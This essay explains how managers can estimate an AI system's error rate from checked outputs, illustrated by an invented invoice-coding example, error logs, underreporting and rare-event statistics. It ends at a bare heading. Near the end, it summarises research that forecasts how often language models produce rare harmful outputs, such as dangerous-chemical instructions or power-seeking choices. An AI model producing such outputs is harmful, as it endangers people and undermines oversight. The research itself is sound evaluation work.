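# How decision-makers should update on single AI errors and on long runs of correct outputs

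## The question, and how evidence changes an estimate of reliability

An AI system's reliability at a given kind of work is measured by its error rate, the share of its outputs of that kind that are wrong. Users cannot observe this rate directly. A vendor may publish accuracy figures, but it measured them on its own test data, which will differ from a customer's documents. Users therefore have to estimate the error rate from outputs that someone has compared with the ground truth, a correct answer that does not depend on the AI.

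Most of these comparisons show that the output was correct, since even a mediocre system is usually right on routine work, but occasionally one reveals an error. How far should managers revise their opinion of the system after an error, and how far after several hundred correct outputs in a row? Probability theory has had a rule for such revisions since the eighteenth century. What managers should do with the revised opinion also depends on what errors and checks cost.

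### The invoice example

Consider a firm that uses AI to code 10,000 supplier invoices a month, which means assigning each one to the right account, cost centre and tax category. This is ordinary work for AI accounting software. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, Chloe Xie and Jung Ho Choi worked with a company whose AI classifies transactions and looks for anomalies, and studied hundreds of thousands of transaction entries from 79 small and midsize firms. Accountants who used the software moved about 8.5% of their time from routine data entry to other work, and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner.

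The managers in the example do not know how often their system makes errors. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that it is either sound, with an error rate of 0.1%, or faulty, with an error rate of 2%. Before anyone has checked its work, the managers put the probability that it is faulty at 5%. Having a clerk check an invoice costs $5, and the check detects 70% of wrong outputs (its catch rate).

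| Quantity | Assumed value | Over 10,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of a sound system | 0.1% | 10 errors |
| Error rate of a faulty system | 2% | 200 errors |
| Error rate of the old manual process | 1% | 100 errors |
| Initial probability that the system is faulty | 5% | |
| Cost of a check | $5 | $50,000 to check everything |
| Catch rate of a check | 70% | 3 errors in 10 get through |
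| Cost of an uncaught error | $2,000 | With no checks, $20,000 if sound and $400,000 if faulty |

The figures are invented, though not outlandish. Medicine offers a rough comparison for the manual process. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, a meta-analysis of 84 papers, gives pooled error rates of 0.29% of fields when one person types in the data, 0.14% when two people do so independently, and 6.57% when staff extract the data from medical records. Coding an invoice takes some typing and some judgement, so 1% is a reasonable guess, even though these rates are per field and an invoice may have several. As for the catch rate, reviewers do miss errors. Internal Auditor described cases in which well-known accounting firms published AI-fabricated data, sometimes citing nonexistent sources, after human reviewers had passed it.

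Few organisations have all these numbers. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, uses an idea from risk analysis: a failure has a frequency, a severity and a chance that someone will catch it before it does harm, and deciding how far to rely on a tool requires evidence on all three. For the AI tools that lawyers use, Williams found studies of how often particular products failed at particular times, but none that graded the severity of the errors or measured how detectable they were. An accounts department filling in the table for its own software would probably have to guess at several rows.

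### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule connects the probability of a hypothesis before a piece of evidence, its prior, with the probability after taking that evidence into account, its posterior. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which divide the probability that a hypothesis is true by the probability that it is false. A 5% probability that the system is faulty is 5 to 95, or odds of 1 to 19. The other ingredient is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Then

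posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a manager picks one invoice at random, the first that anyone has checked, and finds that the AI coded it wrongly. A faulty system miscodes 2% of invoices and a sound one miscodes 0.1%, so the likelihood ratio is 20. The check catches only 70% of errors, but this doesn't change the ratio because the catch rate is the same for both kinds of system. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by 20 gives odds of 20 to 19 that the system is faulty, which is a probability of 20/39, or about 51%.

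The figure is lower than people often expect, because an error that is 20 times as likely from a faulty system implies odds of 20 to 1 that the system is faulty only if faulty and sound systems were equally probable to begin with. Suppose 1,000 firms each buy such a system and check a single invoice, and 50 of the systems are faulty. On average, the 50 faulty systems will produce one error in total, and the 950 sound ones will produce 0.95, because each is very unlikely to err but there are many more of them. A firm that finds an error therefore has about an even chance of having a faulty system.

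A correct output is also evidence, but it is very weak because both faulty and sound systems nearly always get an invoice right. The probability of a correct output is 98% from a faulty system and 99.9% from a sound one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.981, which lowers the probability that the system is faulty from 5% to 4.9%. Likelihood ratios multiply, however, so a long series of correct outputs can be strong evidence. Multiplying them requires that, within each hypothesis, an error on one invoice does not change the probability of an error on the next. Under that condition the order of the evidence does not matter, so an error followed by a correct output leaves the same posterior as the reverse.

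The 51% depends on the assumptions behind it. If the managers had started at 1% instead of 5%, the same error would have raised their estimate to only 17%. If "faulty" had meant an error rate of 0.5%, the likelihood ratio would have been 5 and the posterior 21%. The calculation also treats the error as the first evidence the managers had. If they had already had a record of checked invoices, they would have started from different odds.

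The probability is more useful for decisions when converted back into an expected error rate, which is the average of the two possible rates weighted by their probabilities. The error raises this average from 0.195% to 1.07%, which is more than five times as high.

Few managers will do this sum on paper, but there is some evidence of how close unaided judgement comes to it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. In each of 30 rounds, participants chose whether to let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and then stated how likely the assistant was to be right next time. Their beliefs moved in the direction that Bayes' rule prescribes, but only about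 half as far. Conditions were favourable, since participants saw the correct answer after every round and the assistant erred often enough for them to learn from it. The experiment did not test how people react to an error they expected once in a thousand outputs.

### Belief, reliance and verification

Suppose the managers do get the sum right and conclude that the system is slightly more likely to be faulty than sound. They still have to decide whether to rely on it, in the sense of acting on its outputs, and whether to check those outputs. These two decisions are separate from each other and from the question of the system's error rate.

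Research on human use of automation has long distinguished trust from reliance. Williams follows that literature in treating trust as an attitude towards a tool and reliance as acting on what it produces. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) makes a similar distinction for chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff. A user may doubt an answer and act on it anyway, or reject it without checking it. Of the 18 studies in the paper's table, nearly all measured reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism, so what participants thought often has to be inferred.

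The invoice example illustrates the distinction, beginning with reliance. After the single error, the managers should expect about 107 errors a month from the AI, compared with 100 from the old manual process. That is close to a tie even before counting the clerks' wages, so the system being "probably faulty" is a poor reason by itself to switch it off.

The observed error barely changes the case for relying on the system, but it makes a $5 check clearly worth its price. On average, the check prevents a loss equal to 70% of the probability of a new error times $2,000. That was $2.73 before the observed error and is about $15 after it. These figures leave out the value of what the check reveals about the system.

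The two decisions also affect each other. If clerks check every invoice, even a system known to be faulty lets through 60 errors a month, fewer than the unchecked manual process. Manual coding with the same checks would let through 30, provided reviewers caught their colleagues' mistakes as often as the machine's. A manager therefore cannot sensibly compare the AI with the clerks without knowing how much each one's work will be checked.

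A manager can therefore be right about a system and still make a bad decision. One who knows for certain that the system is sound, but has every invoice checked anyway, spends $50,000 a month to prevent $14,000 of losses. A wrong belief can also lead to a good decision. A manager who thinks a faulty system errs on 10% of invoices, when the true figure is 2%, will have every invoice checked. This is the right decision, because the checks cost $50,000 and prevent $280,000 of losses. Good results over a few months therefore don't prove that the manager has judged the system correctly.

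Bad decisions do not even require bad judgement. In Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a worker makes two separate choices, how much of the work to delegate to the AI (*d*, from 0 to 1) and how much effort to put into verifying it (*s*). The probability that a task ends up correct is

(1 − *d*)·*p*<sub>w</sub> + *d*·[*p*<sub>a</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>a</sub>)·φ(*s*)·*p*<sub>w</sub>],

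where *p*<sub>w</sub> and *p*<sub>a</sub> are the probabilities that the worker and the AI get it right, and φ(*s*) is the catch rate that the effort buys. With a faulty invoice system, full delegation, a 70% catch rate and a clerk who recodes the caught invoices with 99% accuracy, it comes to 99.4%. But the worker sets *d* and *s* by weighing his or her own effort against his or her own rewards, while most of the loss from an error falls on the institution. A clerk who knows the error rate exactly may still check less than the firm would wish, with no bias or misplaced trust involved. In the model small differences in a worker's skill at spotting errors can also produce abrupt jumps, from doing the work by hand to delegating it and barely looking. This is a theoretical result, and how common such jumps are in real offices is unknown.

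Self-reports also suggest that people's trust in a chatbot's answers can be unrelated to whether they check them. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) asked 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students, whether they generally trusted the answers and whether they double-checked before acting on them. About 37% agreed with the first and 67% with the second, and the correlation between the two was .01. This does not prove that trust and checking are independent, and Pyae does not claim that it does. The survey had only one question on each, nobody observed the checking, and the correlation shifted to −.12 when five respondents who had given the same answer to every question were excluded.

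Biswas and colleagues found a closer link between perceived accuracy and reliance. Their participants delegated more rounds to the assistant when they believed it was more accurate. Among people with the same opinion of the assistant, those more confident in their own ability delegated less. The link was looser among accountants. In Xie and Choi's survey of 277 accountants, 62% worried about errors in AI-generated reporting, yet the researchers also found that accountants tended to follow the AI's suggestions on uncertain transactions. The accountants who worried may not be the ones who followed the suggestions, since only about a tenth of those surveyed used AI every day.

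### Two temptations and a disputed claim

Managers may drop a good system after a single failure, an example of what psychologists call algorithm aversion. If the invoice system is sound, returning to unchecked manual coding adds 90 errors a month, at a cost of $180,000. Managers may also make the opposite mistake and stop checking after a long run of successes, which is called automation complacency. If the system is faulty, the firm then loses $400,000 a month, whereas full checking would have limited the combined cost of checks and missed errors to $170,000.

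People are understandably tempted to check AI outputs less. Double-checking can use up the hours the tool was supposed to save, as Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out, and busy workers will cut corners somewhere. Stein, in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, adds that greater reliability can lead people to check even less, because each success is one more reason to think scrutiny is unnecessary.

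Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), lawyers may need to verify less when their earlier experience with a tool gives them a reasonable basis for relying on it. National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) rejects this outright because vendors keep changing their models and settings, so a tool that a lawyer used last week may have changed since. The opinion itself calls the technology "a rapidly moving target".

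Some researchers go further and hold that consistent accuracy calls for more verification. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) bases this view on human eyesight and attention. Human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, so very accurate output can be harder to verify. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, whose work is described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, base their argument on pay. When errors are rare, a reviewer who approves everything without checking will nearly always be right, so it takes larger rewards to make careful reading worthwhile as errors become rarer.

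*The Institutional Window* (2026) models people as gaining skill when they handle an AI's failures and losing it when the AI does the work. To keep their skill constant, they must work a share of cases themselves equal to γ/(φπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the speed at which failures build skill and γ is the speed at which skill fades. This share rises as the AI fails less often. If γ were a thousandth of φ (a ratio chosen for illustration), people would have to work about 5% of cases themselves with an AI that fails 2% of the time, and 50% with one that fails 0.1% of the time. The effect weakens if checking correct outputs also builds skill, but it disappears only if checking them builds as much skill as diagnosing failures.

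These arguments concern different quantities. The objection to the bar association concerns how many outputs a lawyer should check, Bastani and Cachon's paradox concerns the price of a reviewer's attention, and the skill model concerns work that people do themselves from the start. One could accept that attention becomes more expensive as errors become rarer and conclude that a firm should buy less of it.

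At first sight, the arithmetic of a single check seems to support that conclusion. When a system is known to be sound, a $5 check on an invoice prevents an expected loss of $1.40. If reviewers grew so used to correct invoices that they caught only half as many errors, the check would prevent a loss of 70 cents. One manager might see that drop as a reason to improve the checks, and another might see it as a reason to abandon them. But both figures assume that the system is sound, and a manager who has seen only correct outputs does not yet know that.

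## Keeping a record of errors that can be learned from

To judge whether their invoice system is sound, the managers need to know how many outputs the clerks have checked and how many of those were wrong. Without a record, the office soon loses both numbers. If a clerk corrects a wrong tax category without recording it, six months later nobody can say whether it was one of three such errors or one of thirty, or how many invoices the clerks had checked in that time.

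### What to write down

The first step is to decide what counts as one output. The AI in the example gives each invoice three codes, so the firm could count either invoices or codes. If 1% of codes are wrong and the errors are independent, about 3% of invoices will contain at least one error. Either unit works, as long as the firm uses the same one for errors and for outputs checked.

Managers should also write down what counts as an error before checking starts, because staff tend not to record things they don't regard as errors. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) searched hospitals' own reporting systems for cases of harm it had already identified among Medicare patients. Of 266 events, 49% were missing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance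 systems*. In 46% of the missing cases staff had not considered the event to be harm, and in 18% the hospital did not normally record events of that kind. Clerks who correct wrong cost centres without recording them, and report only the mistakes that reach a tax return, would leave similar gaps.

A definition can also separate errors by kind and severity. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers compared AI summaries of 100 emergency visits with the original notes. They recorded inaccuracies, hallucinations (invented content) and omissions separately, and judged how much harm each error could do. The average potential harm was low, but an average can hide a rare, severe error. The $2,000 average cost of an uncaught invoice error could come from ten errors that cost $2,000 each, or from nine that cost $100 each and one that costs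 $19,100. A manager who sees only the number of errors can't tell these cases apart, so each error needs a severity grade. Three grades are probably enough for invoices.

The number of outputs checked matters as much as the number of errors. *Learning without Borders*, a review of error reporting at the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, points out that voluntary reports cannot yield error rates without reliable figures for the population at risk. The public AI Incident Database, which held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, has the same limitation. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) has to use separate estimates of how much people use each kind of system to turn such counts into rates. An accounts department can calculate a rate more easily because it knows how many invoices it processed and can count the ones it checked. It should also record why it checked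 each one. Twelve errors among 40 randomly chosen invoices would suggest an overall error rate of about 30%, but not if the 40 were chosen because they looked suspicious.

A log for the invoice system might look like this, with a row for every output checked, including the correct ones:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Invoice and date of coding | No. 48213, 3 March |
| Type of task | Foreign supplier, credit note |
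| Model version and settings | As the vendor's release notes give them |
| Reason for the check | Audit sample, complaint or suspicion |
| Result | Wrong tax category |
| Severity | Medium |
| Date and manner of discovery | 19 May, supplier's query |

The record includes the model version because a vendor's update can make older results a poor guide. It includes the two dates because errors are discovered late. In April, the record for March will show fewer errors than it will in June, so a manager who compares the latest month with earlier ones may mistake this delay for an improvement. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* corrects for the delay by estimating how long reports usually take to arrive.

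For AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also recommends collecting activity logs, details of the system and information about the tools it used. Public incident databases contain none of these. Firms may also find it hard to assemble their own data. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, lists logs scattered across the infrastructure among the obstacles practitioners face.

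### Why "no complaints" does not mean "no errors"

Complaints are easy to collect, but they are a poor substitute for checks because an error has to get through several stages before it reaches the log. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes these stages for public databases: somebody must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and pass it on. The losses compound, so few errors may reach the log even if no stage loses more than half of them. Suppose somebody notices half of all miscoded invoices, blames the AI rather than the supplier for 60% of those, and tells a manager about 70% of the ones blamed on the AI. If the manager writes down half of those reports, only about 10% of the errors will reach the log.

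Software alarms miss many AI failures. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 publicly documented AI incidents and found that no monitoring alert went off in 19 of them. People discovered those 19 through audits, manual reviews or complaints. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant built on language models. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of them, while more than 4,000 automated tests kept passing during most of the incidents. In one case, an error page got into the data a model was summarising, and the model wrote a fluent analysis of an industry crisis that had never happened. Wu recommends recording how long each failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. Neither study can include failures that nobody has found yet.

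User ratings don't help much either. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) looked at about 36,000 turns of conversation between Google developers and an AI coding assistant, and the developers had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6% of them. A thumbs-up also shows only that the user was satisfied, and a plausible wrong answer can satisfy people.

Hospitals have measured how much goes unreported, because researchers there can compare voluntary reports with what trained observers see. HHS OIG's figure of 49% missing was down from the 86% it found in 2012. *Learning without Borders* cites 10% as the largest share of errors that reporting systems capture. For intensive care, *Beyond Human Error* gives 0.95 medication errors per patient per day under direct observation and as few as 0.02 in voluntary reports, or about one in fifty. At two Australian hospitals,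 clinically important errors occurred in 10.2% of drug administrations and none were reported to the incident system, according to Macquarie University's *Study medication error reporting not indicative of patient safety*. These hospital figures don't show what share of invoice errors surfaces, but they make 10% a reasonable figure to try.

Suppose the AI has coded 1,000 invoices and nobody has complained. If every error led to a complaint, a system with an error rate of 0.3% would get through 1,000 invoices without one only about 5% of the time (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05), and a system with a higher error rate would do so even less often. Statisticians therefore call 0.3% the 95% upper bound on the error rate. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same answer (3/1,000). But if only a tenth of errors lead to complaints, the 0.3% bound applies to the rate of complaints, and the error rate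 could be as high as 3%. In general, the bound on the error rate is about 3/(*sn*), where *n* is the number of outputs and *s* is the share of errors that surface.

| Share of errors that surface | Where such a share might occur | Upper bound after 1,000 outputs with no known error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Comparison with the ground truth | 0.3% |
| 70% | A clerk's check in the invoice example | 0.43% |
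| 10% | Ceiling cited in *Learning without Borders* | 3% |
| 2% | Voluntary reports in *Beyond Human Error* | 15% |
| 0% | Errors that nobody is in a position to notice | No bound |

The absence of reported errors is still some evidence that the system is not faulty. If a tenth of errors are reported, Bayes' rule lowers the managers' probability of a fault from 5% to 0.8%. If only one in fifty is reported, the probability falls to 3.5%. The 0.8% is consistent with an upper bound of 3% on the error rate, even though that bound doesn't rule out a faulty system's rate of 2%. The bound uses only the absence of reports, whereas Bayes' rule also uses the managers' initial belief that a fault was unlikely.

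All of this depends on *s*, which a firm can estimate by auditing. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2015) did this for the two Australian hospitals in *What are incident reports telling us?*, comparing the errors researchers found with those staff had reported. An accounts department could take a random sample of last quarter's invoices, code them again and count how many of the errors had led to complaints. If the audit found 20 errors and two had led to complaints, the estimate would be 10%, though with so few errors the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

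Complaints also give a distorted picture of which errors occur. Suppliers will call if the firm underpays them but may not if it pays them twice. In *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals*, problems with diagnosis or assessment made up 0.8% of incident reports but 16% of the problems reviewers found in the charts of patients who had died. A firm that uses only complaints to improve its software may be working on the wrong errors.

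### What people learn without the right answers

People who work with an AI every day might sense how reliable it is without being told the right answers, for instance by noticing when it contradicts itself or makes claims that sound wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. It argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, which gave it a track record. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers measured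 how often participants switched to its answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, they adopted the adviser's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The second experiment repeated this with 128 students who never learned the correct answers, and they adopted the adviser's answer at nearly the same rate in all three cases (90%, 88% and 89%).

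The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The last question was now the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer on that question. With feedback, participants followed a previously helpful adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the helpful adviser 38% of the time and the consistently wrong one 48% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

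Every participant in that 67% gave up a correct answer. Feedback protected people from the bad adviser, but it also made them easier to mislead once a good adviser went wrong. Knowing that a system has been right four times is useful for judging the system, but it doesn't help people spot an error in its fifth answer.

The fourth experiment recruited adults online, gave all of them feedback, and compared the AI with human advisers. Across all conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them from the start, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. When participant and adviser disagreed in the first conversation, before the adviser had any record, participants still ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time, but with the human's only 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and falls when people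 see errors, rather than building up from successes.

Participants without feedback could partly tell true answers from false ones. In the third experiment's early conversations, the AI persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. But they were no warier of the adviser after resisting several false claims. A clerk could likewise override a few bad codings, judging each on its own merits, without concluding that the system is unreliable.

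If managers never learn how the AI's outputs turned out, their staff's confidence in it is poor evidence of its quality, and so is their own. Auditing a sample of outputs would supply the missing answers, provided the results get back to the people who use the system. The experiments can't show how well this would work in an office. The three that bear most directly on feedback used students at one American university, who earned nothing extra for being right and had only five short conversations each, in a single session. An adviser that is wrong every time is also far easier to detect than software that errs on one invoice in fifty. Accounting software also gives its results without arguing for them. When the third experiment replaced the conversation with a one-line hint, people followed it much less often, 17% of the time against 42%. Without feedback, though, they still did not distinguish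 good hints from bad ones (19% and 16%).

Feedback may not be enough if people have to keep track of an AI's record in their heads. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzes its authors' earlier experiment, in which 240 people saw the correct answer after every round. From one round to the next, participants left their stated belief about the AI unchanged 67.3% of the time. Some may have rounded small changes away. But those whose stated beliefs never changed ended up about 30 percentage points from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21 points for the rest. The researchers suggest testing running summaries of performance, which a written log would make easy to produce.

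### Which cases are comparable

Even with a log of several thousand checked invoices, a decision-maker still has to work out which of them are relevant to the next one. The assistant in that experiment was right 60% of the time on average. It was about that accurate at travel planning, but much less accurate on grammar and much more accurate on pictures.

Something similar can happen with invoices. Suppose that 9,500 of the month's 10,000 are routine and the AI miscodes 0.1% of them, while the other 500 are credit notes, foreign invoices and other unusual items, of which it miscodes 10%. It will make about 60 errors, an overall rate of 0.6%. That is better than the old manual process's 1%, but 5% of the invoices produce more than four-fifths of the errors. A random sample of 200 would include about ten unusual invoices and have a 30% chance of containing no errors. Checking 100 from each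 group would take the same effort and almost certainly expose the problem. The firm could then estimate the overall rate by weighting each group's error rate by its number of invoices.

Published error rates vary at least as much. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6% in studies of medical summarisation, so "medical summarisation" is too broad a class to predict much. Errors can also cluster within a single document. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, which tested data extraction from reports on stroke operations, about three-quarters of the hallucinations involved two items: the side of the blocked vessel and the name of the reopened one. If a firm finds that its AI nearly always gets the account right but often gets the tax category wrong, it should keep a separate tally for each code.

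This might suggest making the classes as narrow as possible, but every split leaves fewer cases in each. Suppose the firm has compared 3,000 outputs with the ground truth and found no errors:

| Number of equal classes | Checked outputs in each | Upper bound on each class's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 300 | 1% |
| 100 | 30 | 10% |

A single class gives a tight bound, but the bound applies to an average that may not describe any particular kind of invoice. If the firm uses a hundred classes, each contains only similar invoices, but the firm knows almost nothing about any one class. Lowering the bound to 0.1% for all ten classes in the middle row would take 30,000 checks and cost $150,000.

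A sensible firm will therefore split only where it has reason to expect errors to differ in frequency or harm, preferably before looking at the results. Otherwise it will find patterns in noise. If ten errors fall at random among a hundred equal classes, the chance that some class gets at least two and looks like a weak spot is more than one in three.

Statisticians use a compromise called partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for a small class towards the overall average. One simple version treats the average as if it came from *S* earlier checks, and estimates the error rate as (*S* × average rate + errors found)/(*S* + outputs checked). Biswas and colleagues use the same formula as their benchmark for how far beliefs should move. If the overall rate is 0.6% and *S* is 100, one error in 30 invoices gives an estimate of 1.2% instead of 3.3%. A larger *S* means the managers expect the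 class to resemble the rest more closely. They may have no reason to expect any resemblance if the invoices are in a new currency or from a company the firm has just bought, and then it is safer to start the count again from zero.

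## What a long run of correct outputs shows

Suppose the clerks have compared 300 randomly chosen invoices with the ground truth and found no errors. A faulty system would process 300 invoices without an error 0.2% of the time, and a sound one 74% of the time. If the managers keep to their original two hypotheses, Bayes' rule therefore lowers the probability of a fault from 5% to less than 0.02%.

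The evidence looks this strong only because the managers ruled out every error rate except 0.1% and 2%. A system that miscodes 0.5% of invoices would code 300 without an error 22% of the time, and its errors would cost the firm five times as much as those of a system with a 0.1% error rate. To learn what a clean run shows about systems like that, the managers have to consider every possible error rate.

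### From a clean run to an estimate

The oldest method is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before anyone checks any outputs.

The derivation doesn't need calculus. Think of the error rate as a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, and give each invoice its own random number from the same range. The AI miscodes an invoice whenever the invoice's number is lower than the error rate. If the first *n* outputs are all correct, the error rate must be the smallest of the *n* + 1 numbers drawn so far. The AI will miscode the next invoice only if that invoice's number is smaller still. A new random number is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 2 places in the ranking, so the probability that it comes lowest is

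1/(*n* + 2).

This is also the mean of the posterior for the error rate. After 300 correct outputs it is 1/302, or 0.33%.

The rule is a special case of the beta-binomial model, in which the prior acts like a set of imaginary earlier checks. If the managers start as though they had seen *a* errors and *b* correct outputs, and then find *k* errors in *n* real checks, their estimate of the error rate is (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). The uniform prior has *a* = *b* = 1. Partial pooling uses the same formula, with *S* equal to *a* + *b*. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, call the number of imaginary checks a "pseudo-count". The larger the pseudo-count, the more slowly real data change the estimate.

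A uniform prior implies that the managers expect half of all invoices to be wrong before they start, even though it sounds neutral. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, sets *a* and *b* to one half each. After 300 correct outputs it gives an estimate of 0.17%, half of Laplace's figure. Such differences usually fade as data accumulate, but they don't in a clean run, because the estimate is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*) and *a* comes entirely from the prior. After 30,000 correct outputs, the Jeffreys estimate is still half of Laplace's. Zhao, Robu and their co-workers distrust convenient priors for safety-critical systems because a good system produces too few failures to outweigh the prior.

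The rule of three, which gave the upper bounds in the discussion of complaints, does not require a prior. A system with error rate *p* gets *n* independent outputs right with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If we set this probability to 0.05 and take logarithms, we get *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*.

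| Correct outputs, with no errors | Laplace's estimate | 95% upper bound | Errors a month at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.33% | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.033% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.0033% | 0.01% | 1 |

The table assumes that outputs are compared with the ground truth. If the clerks' checks catch only 70% of errors, they need about 430 clean checks instead of 300 to bound the error rate at 1%.

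A 95% bound means that a system with a higher error rate would have produced such a clean run less than 5% of the time. People often read it as a 95% probability that the error rate is below the bound, but calculating that probability requires a prior. With a uniform prior, the two calculations give almost identical numbers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied both to self-driving cars, and the required distances differed by one mile in hundreds of millions.

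The claim in each row of the table is ten times as strong as the one above it and needs ten times as much evidence, because the chance of a clean run depends almost entirely on *np*, the expected number of errors. That chance falls to 5% when about three errors are expected, which takes 300 outputs at an error rate of 1% and 3,000 at 0.1%. The first 300 correct outputs do very little to show that the error rate is below 0.1%. A system with an error rate of 0.1% would get all of them right 74% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.01% would do so 97% of the time, a likelihood ratio of only 1.3.

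A firm that wants to show that its system's error rate is below 0.1% will probably need a system much better than that. A system with an error rate of exactly 0.1% would process 3,000 invoices in a row correctly only 5% of the time. If managers required a clean run of 3,000 before using any system, they would reject 19 out of 20 systems with this error rate, even though they consider it acceptable. A record with an error can still support an upper bound on the error rate, though a weaker one.

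### What the bound leaves out

An upper bound on the error rate doesn't limit how much an error might cost. Suppose one invoice in 20,000 triggers a miscoding that leads to a $500,000 tax penalty. The AI would get through 3,000 checks without making this error 86% of the time, but the penalties would cost the firm an average of $25 per invoice, or $250,000 a month. That is more than twelve times the cost of all the errors a sound system makes in the original example. The $2,000 average in that example is also an assumption, and a firm that has found no errors has no data to test it.

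The bound also applies to the error rate, but the number of errors the firm can expect grows with use. Under the uniform prior, after a clean run of *n* outputs, the probability that the next *m* are all correct is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). Any long clean run therefore gives about a 50% chance of another of the same length. After 3,000 correct outputs, the chance of an error-free month of 10,000 invoices is 23%, and the chance of an error-free year is 2.4%. An error-free month in a pilot project is therefore poor grounds for promising that the system will make no errors in a year.

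Besides running more tests, evaluators may be able to learn more from each one. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a harmless answer 99 times and a harmful one the hundredth time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test request was to produce a given behaviour, even if the behaviour never occurred in the test. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities rose as the number of requests grew. The riskiest request in 1,000 is usually more likely to produce the behaviour than the riskiest in 100, and if the increase follows a regular pattern, evaluators can extend it to estimate the probability for the riskiest in 100,000.

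The researchers used a pattern from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. If *p* is the probability that the riskiest of *n* requests produces the behaviour being tested, then −log(−log *p*) rises roughly in a straight line with log *n*. The researchers fitted this line to the ten riskiest requests in each test and extended it to as many as 90,000 requests. The behaviours tested included explaining how to make dangerous chemicals and choosing options that would give the model more power.

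When researchers used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000, the forecast for misuse was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the misuse tests, including those with smaller samples, the figure was 72%. The average forecast was off by a factor of about 50, mostly because many of the probabilities were tiny. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical requests. The experiments also showed that small risks can add up, so that a model is almost certain to give a harmful answer eventually even though no single request is likely to produce one.

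An accounts department could apply this idea by having its AI code each test invoice 100 times, provided the AI's answers vary between runs. An invoice that gets the wrong tax category in three of the 100 runs would probably pass a single check, but the repeated runs show managers where to expect errors as volume grows. This works only if future invoices resemble the test invoices. Jones, Tong and their co-authors varied the number of requests but not the kind, so their results can't show how accurate the forecasts are when customers start using a system for something new.

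### When failures must be extremely rare

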